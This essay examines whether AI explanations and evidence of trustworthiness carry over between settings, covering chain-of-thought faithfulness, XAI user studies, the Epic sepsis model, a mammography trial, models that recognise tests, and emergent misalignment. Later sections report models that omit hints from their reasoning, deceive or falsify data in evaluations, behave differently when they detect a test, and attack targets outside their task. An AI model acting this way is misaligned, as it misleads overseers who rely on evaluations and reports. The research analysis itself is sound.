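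The low figure for consistency with an earlier answer may also be partly due to chance. If a model changes its answer for a reason other than the hint, it has no use of the hint to admit, but the test would still count its explanation as unfaithful. The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, yet 186 answers changed after it. If 186 of the 650 changes in the first row were accidental, and none of these counted as admissions, the rate among the others would be 231 out of 464, or about 50%. The same correction would raise the rate for unauthorised access only from 79% to 84%, so a large difference would remain.

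DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Quoting a single rate for how faithful a model is would therefore be misleading. The rate also depends on which part of the output people read. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers, which may be all that a customer sees.

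These tests are good at showing that a model has left something out, because the researchers know what they added. They are less informative about models that pass, since a model may mention the hint but misdescribe the rest of its reasoning, or leave out an influence that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for problems on ordinary questions without hints, for instance by checking whether a model changes its argument to defend the same answer to two contradictory questions. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

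The difficulty of a question also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what two models wrote in their chains of thought with the answers they would already have given. At each stage, the researchers used a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations, and they also interrupted the model to make it answer immediately. They used a second language model to judge whether the text so far had reached a conclusion.

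On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly requires recall, the probe and the interrupted model usually gave the final answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved at more similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how the methods' accuracy rose as the text went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. The probe, which was trained on MMLU, carried over well to GPQA, and extra training on 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference.

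The text a model writes after reaching an answer early isn't necessarily false, since the model may be checking that answer. But a reader who takes the text as a record of how the model reached its answer will be misled more often on easy questions than on hard ones. Boppana and colleagues didn't test whether models are more likely to acknowledge using hints on hard questions.

### What follows for contextualism

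A bad choice of examples can make a false explanation look convincing. The claim that neuron 221 represents song titles was false before anyone tested it on Wikipedia, and it is false for engineers and auditors alike. Failures of this kind therefore don't support contextualism.

The circuit for sums in digits is different, because its failure on Italian words doesn't make it a wrong explanation of sums in digits. We have to say which inputs we mean, much as we have to say which other applicant we are comparing with the woman who was refused a loan. Similarly, if a model uses different mechanisms for the first and the eighth box, "How does it find the right object?" has no single answer, but the same question about each box might have one. This is contextualism about inputs, and it is compatible with the view that context only settles which question we are asking.

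People's purposes come in when they choose the inputs. Suppose "income plus 5 times years" correctly predicts the network's decision for 99% of applicants from the town but only 60% from the city, and that 5% of applicants come from the city. Overall it is right for

0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% = 97%

of applicants. An engineer who wants to predict the bank's total lending may reasonably call this a good explanation. An auditor who is investigating complaints from the city should not. As when they measured precision differently, they can agree on all the figures and still reach different verdicts, this time because they have chosen different applicants to judge the explanation on.

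An explanation that also covers when the model switches mechanisms could avoid this choice. It would apply to both the town and the city, or to both digits and words. Current research is some way from producing one. De Varda and colleagues can measure how much the model uses the units for digits when it does a sum in Italian, but they don't yet know what computation those units perform.

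## Whether explanations that help people in one task help them in another

An explanation can describe a model correctly on every input and still not help the person reading it. With the formula "income plus 5 times years", the loan officer can predict how the bank's model will score any applicant, but not which applicants will repay. Researchers therefore test explanations on people, usually in a single task and often an artificial one. Anyone who applies the results to other tasks assumes that explanations that help in one task will help in another.

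### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described three levels of evaluation, which differ in how much they assume about transfer between tasks. At the most realistic level, experts do their real work. For example, researchers might test whether doctors diagnose patients better with an explanation than without one. This gives good evidence about that job, but anyone who applies the result to a different job has to argue that the two are alike.

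Such experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers often give ordinary people a simplified task instead, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output from an input and its explanation. Researchers then assume that the simplified task keeps the essential features of the real one. In the least realistic evaluations, which have no participants, researchers score explanations by a formal property, such as how few inputs they mention, and assume that earlier experiments have shown that such explanations help people.

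Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed comparing explanation methods across tasks in a large table, with a row for each real task, a column for each method, and a measure in each cell of how well the method worked. If the same methods worked best for every task, we could choose one without considering the task. But they expected tasks to fall into groups with similar needs. A nurse trying to prevent a medical error and a moderator checking a post for offensive language both have to judge a single case quickly, while a scientist exploring biological data may have days.

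### The average benefit

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people made yes-or-no decisions, and measured the share they got right. On average, people who had an AI system's prediction and an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help (4,589 participants). Most of this benefit seems to come from the prediction. Adding an explanation to the prediction improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If the standard deviation of people's scores were 10 percentage points, this would be about one more correct decision in every 100.

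Even that estimate may be too high. The benefit was 0.28 in the four studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. Feature attributions added 0.11, examples of similar cases added 0.07, and counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02, but the differences between these types of explanation were not statistically significant.

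A small average could hide large benefits in some tasks and harm in others. Haag thinks the effect depends heavily on the setting, and suggests that explanations help when their form suits the mental work a task requires. About half of the variation in the results was beyond what chance would produce, but that share fell to 15% when five extreme results were removed from the 68 comparisons. Removing extreme results always makes the rest look more alike, so this doesn't prove that the effect is the same everywhere, but it does weaken the evidence that the effect varies widely.

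One reason for variation is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes measuring how much room there is before running an experiment. Suppose an officer who made perfect use of the files would judge correctly whether the bank's applicants would repay 80% of the time. If officers already get 78% right, the best possible explanation can add only 2 points, but if they get 60% right, it might add 20. Guo and colleagues also prove that a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from an explanation computed from the file and the prediction, because she could work out the same information herself. Such explanations can therefore help people only by making up for limits in how they use the information they have.

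Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did badly on their own. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 8. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little to what they had already worked out, and changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. An explanation may therefore be more useful in one task than in another even if it describes the model equally well in both.

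An experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single changed value with ones that give a range. It did not confirm the benefits that earlier studies had reported for single values. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which fairness explanations led to fairer parole decisions, a benefit that Haag's measure of accuracy could miss. But the participants were not experts, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the benefit would extend to experts or to other decisions.

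### Four kinds of success

Studies can disagree about whether explanations "help" because they measure different things.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What it means for the loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Ratings of how clear or useful it is | She finds a chart of income and years helpful |
| Trusting the system | Agreement with statements such as "I trust this AI" | She feels comfortable relying on the score |
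| Predicting the system | Share of outputs that people guess correctly | She can tell whom the model will refuse |
| Deciding better | Correct decisions, time taken or money lost | She lends to more of the people who will repay |

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between trust and explainability. They call this "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their analysis. Weak seems right, because it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. The results also differed considerably between studies, and their estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4, depending on the setting.

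People often trust a system for reasons other than its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which local people helped to create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. They appreciated the explanation of how it worked, but trusted it mainly because researchers had made it rather than a company. More trust is also not necessarily an improvement, since the system may not be trustworthy.

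*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the effects of explanations can differ between tasks. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI system judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The system explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, participants were told the true fat content and had to predict the system's answer. In another, they had to judge the meals themselves and could ignore the system.

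People who predicted the system's output preferred and trusted the photographs. Those who judged the meals preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they noticed more of the system's mistakes with the photographs. For example, the system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which a careful participant could discover by comparing the photographs. A designer who relied on people's preferences in the real task, judging the meals, would have chosen the explanation that helped them catch fewer mistakes.

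Because the two experiments used the same meals and almost the same explanations, this is good evidence that liking and trust depend on the task. A later experiment, on matching research papers with reviewers, also found that people's preferences didn't match how well they decided. Most participants who saw highlighted text thought it was helpful, but their decisions were worse (AIhub, *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, 2023).

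### Different subjects and different images

In *Are Explanations Helpful?* (2021), Wang and Yin asked 782 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 to predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about forests. Each person made 32 predictions and could revise them after seeing a model's prediction, either alone or with one of four types of explanation. Wang and Yin tested whether the explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it only when it was right.

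Many of the explanations achieved none of these aims in the task about trees. In the reoffending task, showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction achieved more of them than other explanations did. This may be because people who know nothing about forests can't object to a bad reason for a prediction the way people with some knowledge of a subject can. The tasks also used different data, so knowledge may not be the only cause. Haag's later figures are consistent with Wang and Yin's finding that counterfactuals didn't improve people's judgement of when to trust the model, but they give little support for preferring feature contributions in general.

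*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six methods that highlight parts of an image. It used three sets of images, with about 240 participants for each. One model used the background to tell huskies from wolves, another distinguished two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and a third often confused two kinds of fox. Participants studied some images and the model's answers, with or without highlights, and then predicted its answers for new images without highlights. A score of 1 means that participants who had seen highlights predicted the answers as well as those who had not.

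| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Highlights that ignored the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

None of the six methods helped people with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because highlights show which parts of an image a model uses, but not which features of those parts matter. Snow behind a wolf is easy to recognise, but a highlighted ear doesn't show whether the model is using its pointed shape or its narrowness. They also measured faithfulness by removing the highlighted pixels and checking how far the model's score fell. The methods that did best on this test were not the most useful to people.

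Participants in all three of Colin and colleagues' experiments had the same task, predicting the model's output, although the paper describes the experiments as different uses of explanations (finding a bias, discovering a strategy and understanding mistakes). The images and models changed, so the results are better evidence about different inputs than about different purposes. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. Saliency was one of the worst methods for wolves and one of the best for leaves, but all six methods scored between 1.05 and 1.13 for leaves, and each group had only about 30 people.

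*Transferable XAI* (2026) tested whether people can carry what they learn from one task to another when explanations relate two models, such as one for heart disease and one for diabetes. These explanations helped people most to understand both models' decisions and to report how the same factors mattered in each, but they took more mental effort.

### How explanations increase overreliance

An explanation gives the loan officer a reason to accept a score, and she may find it convincing even when the score is wrong. The following invented figures show how this could make an explanation useful in one place and harmful in another. In the example, rejecting a wrong score always leads to the right decision.

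| | Accepts a right score | Accepts a wrong score | Correct decisions if the model is 80% accurate | Correct decisions if it is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 85% | 50% | 78% | 71% |
| Score with explanation | 95% | 80% | 80% | 65% |

A study of the more accurate model would find that the explanation helps, because it raises the officer's accuracy by 2 percentage points. But overreliance has risen from 50% to 80%, and she would do equally well by accepting every score. If the bank then introduced the model in a city where it was only 60% accurate, the same explanation would lower her accuracy by 6 points, even though she reacted to it in the same way. With these acceptance rates, the explanation helps only if the model is more than 75% accurate. We can't tell from average accuracy alone whether people have become better at recognising the model's mistakes or just more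 willing to agree with it.

Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people decide whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. The paper notes that explanations had generally failed to reduce overreliance in earlier work, and that some researchers thought this was an unavoidable result of how people think. In five studies, 731 participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the payment on offer all affected overreliance.

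The same reasoning applies to the loan officer. If she can check a short file in one minute without an explanation, having one saves her little time. With a long file, an explanation that points to a doubtful entry might cut the work from 20 minutes to two, making her more likely to check. But if the explanation is 20 pages long, she may just accept the score. Her time and incentives are therefore part of the context, along with her knowledge and purpose. Subject matter may be too, since *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations of wrong answers kept people's trust better in medicine and biology than in mathematics and logic.

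### The fraud analysts

A more realistic experiment can reverse the conclusion of a simpler one, even with the same people. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues asked three professional analysts to look for fraud among online purchases that a model was unsure about. The analysts worked faster but much less accurately when they saw the model's score. Adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy.

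Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, recruited the same three analysts and made the experiment more like their normal work. They reduced the share of fraudulent purchases from half, as in the earlier study, to the real rate of 15%, and let analysts pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague. The researchers measured lost revenue as well as accuracy, and treated missing a fraud as several times more costly than blocking a legitimate purchase of the same value. They also added two controls, in which the "explanation" listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

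| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 seconds |
| Details, score and random features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 seconds |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 seconds |

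This time the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. Explanations slowed them down and didn't improve their decisions, but the analysts felt more confident, saying they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. They recognised that the random and irrelevant explanations were poor, but decided about as well with them as with the real ones.

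Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy but also lost the most money. They blocked 8% of legitimate purchases, compared with 12% when they saw the score alone, but they caught only 39% of the fraud, compared with 49%, and missed fraud costs more than blocked purchases. These differences were not statistically significant.

It is unclear why the two studies disagreed, because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once. The fraud rate's effect on the accuracy calculation can't by itself explain the disagreement. If the analysts had caught the same share of fraud and blocked the same share of legitimate purchases in an evenly balanced sample, their accuracy would have been about 69% with the score and 65% with LIME, so explanations would have looked harmful in the earlier study, not helpful. Perhaps the analysts behaved differently because they weren't used to seeing so much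 fraud. Chance or practice may also have contributed, since there were only three analysts and the conditions were in a fixed order.

### Why the results differ

If how good an explanation is depends on the task, as Nyrup and Robinson's account implies, we should expect mixed results across tasks. Buçinca and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence for this, because the task changed while the explanations stayed nearly the same. The evidence is clearest for liking and trust. The two experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed show that the effect on decisions can also vary, but this may come from differences in how much help people needed.

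Another possibility is that many methods describe models badly in every task. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, not much less than the 10 points for LIME. Random highlights contain no information about the model, so they may have helped by making people read more carefully. The results for random features in the fraud study also suggest that people gained little from the content of the real explanations. But this can't be the only reason, because in Colin and colleagues' study, highlights not based on the model were of little or no use, while several of the real methods clearly helped people predict the model's answers for wolves and leaves.

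The studies' results may also differ because many of the studies are small and their designs vary. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey by Rong and colleagues that attributes inconsistent results mainly to differences in method. Haag's finding that studies with a higher risk of bias report larger benefits supports this view, as do the two fraud studies. Study size and design currently seem the most likely reasons for the mixed results on decision accuracy, because the average benefit in the better studies is so close to zero that there is little benefit to transfer from one task to another. They explain less convincingly why people in Buçinca and colleagues' two experiments preferred opposite explanations.

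### An experiment that could decide

To tell these readings apart, researchers need explanations they know to be true. They could use the loan rule and show everyone the same applicants and scores. Some participants, chosen at random, would look for scores the bank had miscalculated, and the others would advise refused applicants on how to reach 60. Within each task, people would receive a feature attribution, a counterfactual or no explanation. Other groups would receive false attributions or counterfactuals, calculated from a rule that gives years in the job a weight of 1 instead of 5.

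A feature attribution might be better for finding mistakes, because its numbers should add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, while a counterfactual might be better for giving advice. If the true explanations showed this pattern, usefulness would depend on the task, and unfaithful methods couldn't be the cause. If the false versions worked as well as the true ones, people would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. If one true explanation worked best in both tasks, the earlier disagreements would more likely be due to bad methods or differences in design. Researchers could then replace the rule with a neural network that gives the same scores, and test whether explanations from LIME or SHAP worked as well as the true ones.

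Researchers should first test people without explanations, as Guo and colleagues recommend, to check that both tasks leave enough room for improvement. They should also measure all four outcomes and record responses to right and wrong outputs separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment that used part of this design. Participants saw both correct and incorrect advice from an AI system, with one of two types of explanation or none, and decided whether to use the advice or do more research.

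Few experiments have been large enough to show whether explanations that help people in one task help them in another. Researchers need about 1,900 people with an explanation and 1,900 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.09 between the benefits in two tasks takes about 3,900 people in each of four groups, which is twice as many people in total as in all the studies that Haag combined to compare explanations with predictions alone. A difference of 0.3 would require only about 350 people per group, so a moderately large experiment could at least show whether the benefit depends heavily on the task.

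## Whether evidence of trustworthiness in one setting carries over to another

Evidence that a system is trustworthy usually comes from a different setting from the one where people want to use it. A hospital considering a system to read scans may have only the maker's tests and results from other hospitals. Only some of this evidence will hold at the new hospital, even if the system stays the same.

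### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a system that tests for a disease has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it raises an alarm for 90% of the people who have the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, meaning it raises no alarm for 90% of the people who don't. Two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Clinic where half the patients have the disease | Clinic where one in a hundred has it |
|---|---|---|
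| Patients with the disease | 500 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 9 |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 450/500 = 90% | 9/108 = 8% |

The system is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients at both clinics, but an alarm is worth far less at the second. If p is the share of patients who have the disease,

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

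The same calculation is simpler in odds. An alarm from this system multiplies the odds of disease by 0.9/0.1 = 9. At the first clinic the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, and at the second from 1:99 to 1:11. A buyer can take the factor of 9 from tests done elsewhere and multiply the local odds of disease by it, if the sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places.

Whether 8% is good enough depends on the speaker's threshold, as Simion and Kelp's theory implies. That figure might be fine if an alarm leads to a cheap blood test, but not if it leads to surgery.

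### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, the American health-records company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, but it did worse in several outside studies than in Epic's own tests. These studies measured its AUROC, the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the results ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model may partly have been predicting doctors' decisions, which vary between hospitals.

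Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The second version did better than the first at all four, and its AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 was in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the first.

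To compare the four systems, Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each one so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score that sets off the alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

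The model was most accurate at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, about half of its alarms at MetroHealth would have been correct.

But they probably wouldn't have stayed the same. The model did worse at the large specialist hospitals in Michigan and Oregon, which treat more complicated patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan. A hospital therefore can't work out how good its alarms will be by combining its own sepsis rate with another hospital's specificity. It can't use another hospital's alarm setting either, since a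 score of 30 is more than twice the alarm level in Michigan but too low to set off the alarm at Emory. These differences remained even though all four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients.

Hospital routines also affect how useful the model is. It can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. They made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. If we include them, the model caught only about 42% of cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory. The same model could be more useful in a hospital with a faster laboratory.

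Even local results may overstate the model's accuracy, because doctors' responses to its alarms can affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt doctors to order both. The researchers think this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the first version. They advise every hospital that adopts the model to test it locally.

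### The Swedish mammography trial

Better evidence exists for one use of AI in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers.

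Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would appear between screenings with AI. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). That interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%. The trial therefore established only that AI was not much worse on this measure, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses.

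The result applies to radiologists working with AI in one country's screening programme, not to AI that reads scans alone. The comparison would also be different in a country where one radiologist normally reads each scan. The trial used a single product, version 1.7.0 of Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Sweden invites most women for screening every 18 to 24 months, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. With longer gaps, more cancers would probably appear between screenings, with or without AI.

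Some of the evidence is more general. Sensitivity improved consistently across ages and breast densities, so a programme with older women, for example, has some reason to expect the same improvement. The improvement didn't extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

The rate of disease also matters. The trial's figures imply that radiologists using AI called back about 21 women in every 1,000 for further tests, and that about six of them, or 30%, had cancer. If cancer were half as common and the accuracy were the same, about 18% of the women called back would have it.

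### Models that can recognise a test

A hospital can test a sepsis model on the one task it is used for. People use a single language model to write software, draft contracts and ask about their health, so its developer cannot test every use. Developers test a sample of tasks and assume that the model will behave similarly elsewhere. This assumption may fail if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

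In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was looking at. The AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, was between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Some of this may reflect the choice of transcripts, because whichever model was judging tended to see conversations with Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues point out that they measured what models can do when asked, not whether models think about tests unprompted or act differently because of them.

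Researchers can also look inside a model for the ability to tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in each of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7. Anthropic found that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish the two, but that this awareness had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

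How much this matters depends on whether recognising a test changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the tasks it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real use. It recognises 90% of tests, and mistakes 10% of real tasks for tests. Testers will see it misbehave in

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

of tasks, but users will see it misbehave in 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%. If it misbehaved equally often in both cases, its ability to recognise tests would make no difference.

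It is hard to tell whether a model behaves better because it knows it is being tested. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes how Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, revised its view of whether this was true of GPT-5. The model deceived less often in samples where it said it was being tested, but the difference came from comparing different test scenarios. In an invented example, a model notices the test in 80 of 100 samples in one scenario and deceives 5% of the time, whether or not it notices. In a second scenario, it notices in 20 of 100 samples and deceives 25% of the time, again whether or not it notices. Across both scenarios, it deceives in 9% of the samples where it notices and 21% of those where it doesn't, although noticing had no effect in either scenario. Apollo found no consistent link within individual scenarios and no longer considers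 the overall correlation clear evidence that awareness made GPT-5 behave better, though it can't rule this out. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's behaviour did change.

Developers often monitor how frequently a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam did this in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar, except in a test of prompts designed to get round safety training. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

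Evidence from tests may carry over better when the tests are more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from employees' past work. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol received 73. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The models' stated awareness of being tested therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness might explain some of it.

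Apollo was more cautious about its own tests of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being tested in 41% or 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo had only three days for testing and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. In 2025, Anthropic went further and withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often recognised the tests and that the company did not trust them to represent real situations.

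Some of this awareness may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't use these models for yet. A model that knows this has good reason to suspect that such a task is a test, however realistic the details.

Even if a model doesn't suspect that it is being tested, a perfect score is good evidence only about the kind of task tested. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so 300 passes are good evidence of a failure rate below 1% on tasks of that kind. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra never attacked a decoy outside its assigned task. But in a simulation by the AI Security Institute, it attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499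 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that this environment was simulated, so it may behave better in reality than these results suggest.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Some changes in a model show up in very different settings, even though these results suggest that behaviour depends heavily on the setting. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers all contained security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example by recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.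 Betley and colleagues call this spread of harmful behaviour emergent misalignment.

In Betley and colleagues' tests, the same training with secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. They suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to express. A model that learns to give people bad code without warning them may be learning something more general about how to treat people.

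*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives a possible reason why training a model to do harm in one narrow task can make it harmful in others. Models can learn to do harm only in the narrow task, but learning to do harm in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this effect, which is a reason to be careful about intuitions on what will carry over.

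In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested how generally training on harmful data about one subject causes misbehaviour on others, using eight models and 13 harmful datasets. They used 3,202 test items, leaving out those on the same subject as the training. The harmful training caused misbehaviour on other subjects. For most of the models, they also tested versions trained on good answers to the same prompts, and these showed almost no misbehaviour. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in quite different ways. One might be more deceptive and another more willing to give dangerous instructions, so a single misalignment score is a poor guide to what a model will do in a particular job.

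The effect can also depend on context. Betley and colleagues found that it was stronger when questions resembled the training data, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found cases where it appeared only when there was such a resemblance. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed 20% insecure code with ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned under standard conditions, but 22.3% were when the model had to format its answers like code. They also trained GPT-4.1 on flawed code that users had requested for teaching, which had seemed harmless in the earlier study,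 and found misalignment when the questions contained cues similar to those in the training data.

All these models were deliberately given harmful training, so we can't use the experiments to estimate how common such problems are in ordinary models. The experiments do show that a disposition can be general without appearing in every setting. They also suggest that bad behavior in one setting is stronger evidence about other settings than good behavior is. If a model gives malicious advice about money, we have reason to worry about its medical advice, but good financial advice may only mean that the questions didn't bring out a problem.

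### Moving the loan model abroad

Suppose the bank wants to use "income plus 5 times years" in another country. It can prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, whoever the applicant is and wherever they live. A proof that covers all possible inputs carries over to new settings better than any other evidence, but it guarantees only the property that was proved. If the new branch records income in a currency worth a hundredth as much, every applicant's income figure will be a hundred times larger and the bank will approve almost everyone, even though the proof still holds.

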